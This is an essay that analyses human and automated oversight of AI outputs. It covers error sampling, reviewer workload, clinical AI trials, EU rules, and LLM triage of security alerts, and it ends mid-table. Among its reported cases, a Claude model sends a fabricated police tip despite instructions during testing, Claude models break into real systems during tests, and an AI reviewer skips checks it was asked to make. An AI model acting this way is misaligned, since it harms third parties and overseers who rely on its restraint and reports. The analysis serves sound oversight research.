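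Under these assumptions, a more accurate model needs much less checking, contrary to the paradox. But with either model, about 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error after checking, because the checker uses the whole improvement to save time. To reduce that share, an organisation has to make errors easier to find, for example by having the model link each claim to its source.

Deciding how much to check requires knowing the error rate. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review drafts containing nine figures from company filings, with each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. When he gave it the true error rate of 30 per cent, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3 per cent, it usually checked nothing, which was reasonable on that information, since nine lookups would take 27 minutes and the expected loss from skipping them was 18 minutes. A wrong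 figure then remained in 22.5 per cent of the drafts. Telling the model to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment tested an AI reviewer, so people might respond differently.

### What a clean sample shows

An organisation can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. If it checks 300 outputs and finds no errors, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, if n outputs contain no errors, the upper limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

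To show an error rate below 0.1 per cent, the organisation must check about 3,000 outputs and find no errors. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours. A single error in the sample of 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6 per cent.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the calculation requires independent results and a constant error rate. Errors often cluster, however. In one of Lijo's tests, 140 drafts contained no errors, which gives an upper limit of 2.1 per cent on the error rate. But the drafts came from only 20 sets of company filings. If drafts from the same set tend to be right or wrong together, the test has closer to 20 independent observations than 140, and the limit is about 14 per cent.

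A low average error rate can also hide a dangerously high one in a small category of work. If 1 per cent of a firm's memos concern foreign law and half of those are wrong, these errors affect only 0.5 per cent of all memos. A random sample of 300 would contain about three foreign-law memos, and more than a fifth of the time it would include none of the wrong ones, so the firm has to sample foreign-law memos separately.

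A clean sample also stops supporting the limit once the model, the law or the documents change. Williams warns that a model's performance can change within the same named version, and that a new statute or ruling can make an unchanged tool wrong. A tool tested on short documents may fail on long ones.

Reviewers also miss errors, so a sample in which they find none may still contain some. If they catch only 40 per cent of errors, finding none in 300 outputs shows that the error rate is below 2.5 per cent, not 1 per cent. To show that it is below 1 per cent, the organisation would need to check about 750 outputs and find no errors.

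Williams argues that statistical methods don't apply to generated legal documents, because each is a particular piece of writing and not a sample from a fixed set. This is persuasive for an unusual brief but too strong for thousands of similar letters. A firm that sends such letters can estimate their error rate, though it still won't know whether the next one is right.

### Choosing what to check

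Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 5 per cent of them wrong. An error costs $10,000 in 100 of the outputs and $200 in the other 900. A check costs $30 and catches 60 per cent of errors. Suppose also that the 100 outputs with the lowest confidence scores contain half of the errors of each kind. The expected costs are:

| What the organisation checks | Cost of checking | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
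|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $59,000 | $59,000 |
| Everything | $30,000 | $23,600 | $53,600 |
| 100 at random | $3,000 | $55,460 | $58,460 |
| The 100 with the lowest confidence | $3,000 | $41,300 | $44,300 |
| The 100 with the costliest errors | $3,000 | $29,000 | $32,000 |

Checking everything costs too much here because a check on a low-stakes output is worth only $6 (0.05 × 0.6 × 200). Checking every output makes sense when each check is very cheap or the law requires it. Confirming that a cited case exists is often both cheap and legally required. Reading each case to see whether it supports the argument takes longer, and software can't yet replace the human reader. Liu and colleagues found that misrepresented content was the hardest type of citation error for every automated checker they tested.

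Using confidence scores to choose which outputs to check works only as well as the scores predict errors. If they did no better than chance, the confidence row would match the random row. Even with good scores, this method misses errors that the model makes confidently.

Reviewers can choose which outputs to check by the harm an error would cause. This does not depend on the model's confidence in its answer, but someone has to know in advance which errors would be serious. That is fairly easy for appeal deadlines and drug doses. It is harder when the model's answer determines how serious a case looks, as when it describes a symptom as harmless. It is best to use both confidence and harm, ranking outputs by the chance of error multiplied by the harm it would cause, so that reviewers check a doubtful answer about a dose before a confident one.

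Random checks find few errors for their cost, but they are the only one of these partial methods that measures the error rate among outputs nobody would otherwise look at. In the example, 300 random checks of the low-stakes outputs would cost $9,000, as much as all the errors in that group would cost. The sample is worth paying for if the result will guide the checking of many thousands of later outputs, or if the organisation is unsure that the group really is low-stakes.

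## What a human check needs in order to work

Whether reviewers prevent harm depends on when they see an output and what they can use to judge it. A reviewer can approve an output before it takes effect, supervise the system as it works and interrupt it if necessary, or audit its records afterwards. Organisations call all three human oversight. Only approval, which is what people usually mean by a human in the loop, gives the reviewer a chance to stop every error before it does harm.

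### Approval, supervision and audit

Approval suits outputs that are hard to take back, such as a court filing or a prescription, but each output has to wait for a person.

A supervisor lets the system carry on unless something goes wrong. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of this arrangement in Boston. Before an urgent-care appointment, 100 patients described their symptoms in a text chat with AMIE, a Google system built on a language model. AMIE told them about possible diagnoses without waiting for anyone's approval. A doctor followed each chat on a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if the patient or someone else was in danger, if the chat caused serious distress, if there was a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the doctor talked to the patient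 and corrected any errors.

No doctor had to stop any of the 100 chats, but with so few chats the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The study also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, some of which would probably have led to stops. This kind of supervision is useful for testing a new system, but it saves little time because it occupies a doctor for the whole conversation.

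An audit can cover far more outputs, but it comes too late to prevent the first harm. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip included a made-up memory of someone in the area who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they allowed the model to submit forms.

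Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the "two-month delay" in detection and reporting unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. The tip therefore misled no investigator, but Anthropic's own checks played no part in preventing that.

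A person asked to approve the message would have seen within seconds that a program can't remember seeing anyone in a street. But approving every step of a large automated test would take a lot of staff time. A ban on submitting forms would have taken less, if the model had obeyed it. The audit still had some value, since Anthropic could notify the agencies concerned and change its training. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

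Audits can also miss what they are looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts, so it did not discover a fourth, which occurred in January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. No team of people could read that many, but a Claude model reviewing other Claude models' transcripts is not an independent check.

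### An approval button pressed 200 times

A formal approval step can change almost nothing. If a reviewer has to approve 200 model outputs in an eight-hour shift, each by pressing a button, they have 2.4 minutes for each output, or 2.1 if they take an hour of breaks.

The reviewer needs evidence beyond the model's own summary, because a summary can be internally consistent and still leave out the fact that matters. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model interviewed an actor playing a patient and then wrote a note for a doctor. The note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and so treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor who read only the note could easily have found this reasoning sound, and would have had to read the interview to notice the omission.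 In 2.4 minutes a reviewer can compare a short letter with a linked record, but doesn't have time to read a long transcript too.

A reviewer who must check 200 outputs in an eight-hour shift has an average of 2.4 minutes for each, but how the reviewer is allowed to divide that time matters more than the average. If a routine output takes one minute and a doubtful one takes 15, the reviewer can investigate 20 doubtful outputs and still finish on time (20 × 15 + 180 × 1 = 480 minutes). With 60 doubtful outputs, the same work takes more than 17 hours. The check can therefore work if most outputs are routine and there is a good way to pick out the doubtful ones, but not if most outputs need real thought.

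Someone who notices an error must also have the authority to stop the output, and must be able to use it without serious difficulty or penalty. Suppose a reviewer has 200 outputs to check in an eight-hour day, and approving takes one click while refusing requires a written explanation that takes ten minutes. Refusing 15 outputs takes two and a half hours, which leaves less than two minutes for each of the other 185. A daily target of 200 approvals would discourage refusals even more. If a reviewer almost never refuses, the model may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped checking, and the refusal rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

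Feedback on missed errors can show a reviewer whether the checking works. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 outputs per shift, 2 per cent of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches 40 per cent of those. On average, 2.4 wrong outputs get through each shift, or more than 500 in a year of 220 shifts. A client or patient may discover some of them months later, but unless someone traces them back to the check, the reviewer never finds out and may conclude that the checking is going well.

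To measure how many errors a reviewer catches, an organisation can also plant outputs with known errors in the queue and withdraw them before they take effect. Planting four per shift gives 80 over 20 shifts, enough to estimate the share caught to within about 11 percentage points. The planted errors should resemble real ones and include omissions, or the estimate will probably be too high.

### Competence, and how it fades

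A reviewer has to know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer, but someone who only approves answers gets little practice in working them out. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the control of industrial processes. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.
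2. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who now only watches gradually becomes an inexperienced one.
3. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which usually demands more skill than normal running.
4. So the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most investment in training.

Bainbridge also pointed out that early automatic plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have this experience. The same could happen in a law firm where a model drafts all the memos that trainees used to write. She added that when a computer decides faster than people can, or takes more into account, the person watching can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. A reviewer with 2.4 minutes per output is in much the same position.

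Some evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

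Critics replied that the study was observational, so other changes could explain the fall. Nobody had randomly assigned patients to the two periods, or to examination with or without the software once the centres had it. The total number of examinations, including those with the software, also rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths.

Examinations with the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also less than the 28.4 per cent before its introduction. Since such software usually raises detection, this suggests the patients or the workload had changed too. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have come to rely on the highlights and looked less actively without them, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study gives good reason to measure unaided performance, but it is weak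 evidence of how much skill doctors lose.

Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual control, or practice on a simulator where that is impossible. If the reviewer with the button worked out five cases a day from scratch, at 15 minutes each, this would take 75 minutes, about a sixth of the shift. The answers would show whether the reviewer still has the skill. But this would leave only about two minutes for each of the remaining 195 outputs, so an organisation that wants to keep its reviewers competent has to give them fewer outputs to check.

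### A doctor who must approve the advice

Vedadi and colleagues, at Google, tested an approval step that required competent reviewers and gave them the evidence. Their system, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second program screens each message for such advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a structured medical note and a draft message to the patient. An experienced doctor sees both beside the full transcript and can edit them. The patient receives no individual advice until the doctor either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

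Actors played each of 60 patients three times, talking once to g-AMIE, once to an early-career doctor, and once to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same restrictions as g-AMIE. The overseeing doctors did not know who had conducted each interview.

| Who interviewed the patient | Draft message accepted, with or without edits | First diagnosis correct, by an AI rater | Cases in which edits improved the diagnoses |
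|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 93.3% | 81.7% | 6.7% |
| Early-career doctors | 80% | 53.3% | 20% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 93.3% | 63.3% | 16.7% |

The edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse for 13 of 60 patients (21.7 per cent) and better for four. For the other two groups, edits generally helped. This matches the earlier calculation, in which the same reviewer lowered a weak model's error rate but raised a strong one's.

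Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the pattern may partly be regression towards the mean, because good answers have more room to get worse. The overseeing doctors had no specific training for the task, and they may have had different priorities from the independent doctors who rated their edits. Those raters judged that 43.3 per cent of the messages to g-AMIE's patients had not been edited appropriately. But the overseeing doctors consistently corrected invented details in the notes, and their edits improved g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up.

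Overseeing g-AMIE still took doctors about 60 per cent as long as a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long. Doctors could either approve a message or refuse it and arrange a consultation. They wanted more choices, such as putting a question directly to the patient, which could have let them settle a small doubt.

An approval step also works only if nothing bypasses it. Raters found no individual advice in 90 per cent of g-AMIE's interviews, and nothing that was definitely advice in the rest. They found no individual advice in 71.7 per cent of the early-career doctors' interviews. One of these doctors told a patient about planned blood tests before the overseeing doctor had seen the case.

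The Boston study, by many of the same researchers, tested a related version of AMIE with real patients. In 90 per cent of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis found in medical records eight weeks later. Raters who did not know the source judged its diagnoses and plans about as good overall as those of the clinic's own staff, although the staff's plans were more practical and cost-effective. But the study used live supervision instead of approval, so it can't show how well an approving doctor catches errors with real patients.

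### A model that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, an AI tool checks the clinicians' work. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, examine patients and decide on treatment. The tool, AI Consult, is built on GPT-4o and reads the electronic record in the background each time an officer completes an important part of it. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can still reject its advice.

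This arrangement avoids several difficulties of approval. The officer already knows the patient, keeps practising the skill, and spends extra time only when an alert appears. A model error does harm only if it persuades the officer to change a sound decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers who were randomly assigned, within each clinic, to work with or without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of 5,666 records without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with it made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in about 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in about 14. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the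 analysis.

The first month went less well. An earlier version of the tool had waited for officers to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60 per cent of visits. The new version ran on every visit and required officers to acknowledge red alerts, but they often did so and changed nothing. To measure the alerts' effect, Penda also ran the tool silently for officers who saw no alerts, and compared how often visits in each group ended with a serious problem unresolved. At first the two groups hardly differed.

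Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed each officer how often they left serious problems unresolved compared with their peers. Many were surprised by their own figures. The rate of unresolved problems fell substantially. The share of visits that triggered a red alert also fell during the study, from 45 to 35 per cent, which suggests that officers were learning to avoid the problems in advance. Some may only have learned what to write in the record to avoid an alert. Even so, these results are more hopeful than the colonoscopy figures.

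Timing also mattered, because the authority to change a decision is most useful before the decision has been announced to anyone. Penda had first considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Officers who wrote up their notes later also received the advice too late to use it.

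*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, describes a trial designed mainly to measure the effect on patients. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without an AI support tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with AI support and 2.0 per cent without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* concludes that the tool was safe and improved the quality of clinical decisions, but did not significantly change short-term outcomes.

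Better decisions may still help some patients. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child whose condition a specialist later confirmed. But few treatments fail within two weeks in ordinary primary care, so even a good check can't lower the failure rate much. According to epocrates, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest improvement. The evidence so far supports the claim that the tool prevents errors in the records doctors reviewed, but does not yet show that patients recover better.

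### What the rules demand

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal duties. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including certain medical devices and systems used by courts, employers and banks. Providers must design them so that people can effectively oversee them. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation;
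- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

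These provisions cover authority and competence well, but they address evidence less directly, through the duty to make the output interpretable. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or requires anyone to tell overseers which errors they missed. The button could satisfy much of the wording if the reviewer had a training certificate and a working "refuse" option. A regulator could still object that a person with 2.4 minutes per case does not oversee the system effectively, but would have to rely on the general word "effectively".

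None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the duties will not cover much of the expert work that models now do. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that assists a judge but not a lawyer's ordinary drafting tool, and software used solely for cybersecurity does not count as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

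Professional rules fill part of this gap. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, issued guidance on supervising AI-assisted work in June 2026. Its code of conduct already requires solicitors who supervise others to do so effectively, and holds them accountable for the work done through those they supervise. A year before the guidance, in a judgment about invented citations, the High Court in London called on the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical and effective measures. Leaders' involvement matters because, although a solicitor can look up a citation, only the firm's managers can decide how many drafts that solicitor has to approve in a day.

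The AI Act mostly sets requirements that the system and its overseers must meet before anything goes wrong. The solicitors' code instead holds a named professional responsible for the result, which gives that person a strong reason to check it but doesn't provide the time or evidence to do so.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that these policies can do harm. Green compared 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms with research on how people work with automated advice, and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring human oversight therefore makes a faulty or controversial tool look safe enough to use, and lets agencies and vendors avoid asking whether anyone should use it at all.

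A hospital might reject a model that sends out a wrong recommendation 2 per cent of the time, but accept it if a person must approve each recommendation. If that person catches 40 per cent of the errors, the rate falls only to 1.2 per cent, even if they never replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. The hospital may have accepted a tool that it would also have rejected at 1.2 per cent.

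One reply to Green is that people's ability to oversee a tool depends on the design. The law students in the Los Angeles court experiment, for example, did better with an assistant that highlighted the evidence. At Penda, the same alerts had little effect in the first month and much more after coaching. Green's evidence and the g-AMIE edits are therefore reasons not to assume that oversight works, but they do not show that it must fail.

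Without a human check, even the errors that reviewers do catch would get through. But Green does not propose to remove people and leave everything else unchanged. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This process would delay the use of algorithms, including some that would have done more good than harm. A trial with planted errors would be a modest burden for a system that decides thousands of cases, though perhaps not for one that drafts a few letters a week.

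In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car built to collapse in a crash. A crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator of an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Accounts of the crash emphasised the pilots' mistakes. Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

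The reviewer who presses the approve button is exposed to blame in the same way. The log has the reviewer's name beside every approval, including those of the 500 or so errors that get through in a year, but nothing about the manager who set the quota or the developer whose interface displayed only a summary.

Defenders of personal responsibility reply that clients and patients need an identifiable person to turn to, and that people check more carefully when they will have to answer for a mistake. Professionals already accept responsibility for work they delegate. Sometimes the person closest to the mistake also deserves the blame. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* could have looked up their cases in a law library, had the training to do it, and were free not to file the brief.

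Elish's objection concerns people who had limited control, so it does not excuse those lawyers. It fully applies to a reviewer who had 2.4 minutes and no access to the source. If an organisation recorded, with each approval, which evidence the reviewer could open and how many other outputs were waiting, an investigator could work out after a failure whether the reviewer neglected a check or never had a realistic chance to make one.

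## Security operations: deciding which alerts to close

In a security operations centre (SOC), the output to check is often only a short verdict on an alert, usually that it is harmless. If that verdict is wrong, no client or patient will complain, and the attacker has good reason to stay quiet.

### From a log entry to a verdict

Mail servers, web servers and firewalls log their activity. A SOC collects these logs in one searchable system and runs detection rules over them. Every record that matches a rule produces an alert. Some rules are very broad, and the one behind the rebecca.blake alert matches every successful mailbox login.

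A first-tier analyst, or a program doing the same job, reads the alert and searches the logs for context. For a login, that means checking what else the account did, which machines the same address contacted, and whether such logins happen every day. The analyst or program then closes the alert or escalates it to a more experienced analyst for a full investigation.

*Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes six months inside a company's security operations center (SOC), where analysts had to combine information from several sources to close an alert with confidence. Analysts who could not write a good search in a reasonable time asked the affected user instead. The user's answer is valuable because it does not depend on the search that produced the verdict. But users can be slow to reply, and in the meantime the SOC may have to lock an account over what turns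 out to be a false alarm.

### When one alert in a thousand is real

Suppose that a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and that 10 of them come from real attacks. A classifier escalates 95 per cent of the real ones (its sensitivity) and closes 99 per cent of the harmless ones (its specificity). An average day then looks like this:

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
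| Harmless | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

Analysts have about 109 alerts to investigate instead of 10,000, but fewer than 9 per cent of the 109 are real attacks. There are so many harmless alerts that wrongly escalating just 1 per cent of them produces ten times as many escalations as the attacks do.

Real alerts may be rarer still. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large SOC that linked only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts to true attacks. At that rate, the same classifier would escalate about 101 alerts a day, and fewer than 1 per cent of them would be real. The paper also reports that analysts facing a steady stream of false alarms start to skim alerts by severity or suppress whole categories.

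In the first example, the classifier wrongly closes one real alert every two days. An auditor who rechecks a random 100 of the 9,891 daily closures has about a 1 per cent chance of rechecking any given missed attack. The auditor would come across a missed attack about once every 200 days, and would still have to recognise it. A day's audit that finds no errors is no reassurance either, because by the 3/n rule it is compatible with an error rate of up to 3 per cent among closures. That would be nearly 300 missed attacks a day, when there are only ten real alerts.

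### Five ways to investigate an alert

Tsegai and colleagues compared AIDA with the five simpler methods on their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, which replays four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working log-search system. A program receives one alert and must decide what to search for and when to stop. All five methods used GPT-4.1 and the same search tools on the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

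| Method | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
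| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) |

The simplest method did best, even though Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may well miss fewer attacks. The records of the investigations are more informative than the ranking because they show how the errors happened.

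The five methods closed many attack alerts after searches that found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6 per cent of the attack alerts for which its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search returned something. Together, the five methods closed 1,148 alerts after investigations that returned no records. Of these alerts, 18.4 per cent belonged to the attack, about the same share as in the whole test set, so an empty search was practically no evidence that an alert was harmless.

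Four of the five methods also gathered less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating. Closing an alert should require more evidence, because closed alerts usually don't get the second look that escalated ones do.

Self-review made both methods less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 errors and making 79 right answers wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases, it had found no new record and had only reinterpreted the old ones. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 errors and made 132 right answers wrong. Self-Refine's review mainly wasted analysts' time, raising false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification's review was more dangerous, because it reduced the number of attack alerts escalated from 121 to 67.

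The methods did not all miss the same attacks. A SOC that escalated every alert flagged by any of the five would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, but it would have sent 27 per cent of all alerts to its analysts. Self-Consistency's majority vote escalated only 8.5 per cent of all alerts but missed more than half of the attack alerts.

### A stricter standard for closing

In AIDA, the model plays three roles. A Strategist searches the logs and commits to a verdict, citing the supporting records. An Adversary looks for faults in that verdict and sees the records but not the Strategist's reasoning. A Judge then decides or orders another round of searches. The Judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert, and either a positive harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation to close it.

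AIDA missed seven attack alerts, 3.1 per cent of those in the test. It escalated 230 alerts, 18.4 per cent of the total, and only 12 of these were false alarms. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

The researchers' tests suggest that the separate challenge and judgement did not cause the fall in missed attacks. On a subset of 300 alerts with 54 attacks, the Strategist alone missed four, as did the complete system. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated.

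So the fall in missed attacks probably came from how the Strategist investigates. Its instructions say that wrongly closing an alert is far worse than escalating one needlessly, that finding no related activity does not make an alert harmless, and that a suspicious web request may be the only sign of a scan. Tsegai and colleagues did not test the effect of these instructions separately. If they account for most of the improvement, it took relatively little computation, because the Strategist alone used less than a fifth as much text as the complete system.

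The challenge and judgement are still worth having where attacks are rare, because they reduce false alarms. Without the Judge's 31 corrections, AIDA would have raised 43 false alarms among the 1,022 harmless alerts instead of 12. At those rates, the 9,990 harmless alerts in the earlier example would produce about 420 false alarms a day instead of 117.

### Two rules that cover nearly every attack

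Two detection rules, one for web-server errors and one for repeated errors from the same source, produced 220 of the benchmark's 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. Anyone who knew this could escalate every alert from those two rules and close all the others. That would miss 5 attack alerts (2.2 per cent) and raise no false alarms, which is better than AIDA and requires no language model.

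Nobody could have known this in advance, and on a busy public website harmless visitors would probably trigger the first rule too. But it means that AIDA's 3.1 per cent miss rate mostly measures how well it recognises one kind of activity, automated website scanning. AIDA missed 3 of the 220 scanning alerts and 4 of the 5 others, which came from a scan for network services and an attempt to gain administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, and three of the misses had log entries identical to harmless ones. Still, the overall miss rate shouldn't be applied to other kinds of attack.

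A second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft, gives some evidence that AIDA's results generalise. AIDA found 19 of the 20 attack alerts, with two false alarms, but with so few attacks the true detection rate could be as low as about 76 per cent. Performance also depends heavily on the choice of model. In AIDA, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B found only 5 of 54 attack alerts.

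Counting alerts may also exaggerate the danger. All 225 attack alerts in the main test came from one campaign, and even Direct-Prompt escalated 134 of them. An analyst who properly investigated any one of those would have had a good chance of finding the rest. But an intruder who logs in once with a stolen password may produce only one alert, and wrongly closing it hides the whole attack.

### Fixed rules before the model

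*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) counts attacks instead of alerts. The study simulates 26 types of attack on a company with 200 employees, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Ordinary software combines weak signals about the same person, machine or service into alerts, and a language model then decides which alerts analysts will see. An attack is "erased" if the model closes every alert about it.

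When the model could decide on every alert, it closed about 90 per cent of the false alarms, but it also dismissed 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected. Canale then built a version in which fixed rules decide first. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a high risk score go straight to analysts. The model may close other alerts only if it judges them harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

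| Arrangement | Attacks detected before the model | Attacks erased | False alarms a day after the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite rules on every alert | 39 | 17 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 4 rules on every alert | 39 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Fixed rules first, then Gemini 4 (three simulated worlds) | 127 | 0 | 5.8 |
| The same, in three fresh worlds | 128 | 4 | 5.8 |

The result in the third row rests on only 25 of the 127 attacks, because the other 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdicts. The model erased none of those 25, but a true rate of more than 10 per cent could also produce that result. In the fresh worlds, it erased 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdicts. Over both sets, it erased 4 of 48, or about 8 per cent, still far below the 31 per cent for the same model without the fixed rules.

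Gemini 4 had not become good at recognising attacks either. Most of the protection came from the fixed rules and the overlapping alerts. In the first three worlds, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack. Those attacks could still be detected because each had set off at least one other alert, on a different account or machine, that stayed open.

A rule based on the model's stated confidence is weaker than it appears. Canale also trained a small model to replace Gemini, and it gave 0.9 confidence for every answer, so the confidence requirement never stopped it from closing an alert. One version erased 15 of the 25 attacks. The risk score came from outside the model and did not have this problem.

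The simulation favours the system in several ways. Every part of the company keeps complete logs, and the 200 employees face dozens of attacks a day. Even so, the detection stage missed 82 of the 209 attacks in the first three worlds. These attacks never reached the model, so no review of closed alerts would have found them. The complete system detected 88 per cent of attacks whose types had been used to tune its rules, but only 17 per cent of attacks whose types had been held back from tuning.

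The results were much worse on real data. Canale ran the detection methods on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included a staged attack by a test team. Even with up to 100 false alarms a day, the methods detected the team's activity only once. The laboratory data came from a single kind of log, with no records linking accounts to people and devices, so the methods had little to combine. But many organisations have incomplete logs too.

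### How analysts use these tools

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, report on an assistant that they built for a university's SOC, where two of them had worked as analysts. It searches the logs and drafts a report, but it cannot close an alert or change any system. Six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 real alerts between April and July 2026. They reused at least part of the draft's text in 91 per cent of cases but kept its verdict in only 67 per cent. The study's figures yield this comparison of the verdicts:

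| Assistant's verdict | Alerts | Analyst: harmless | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
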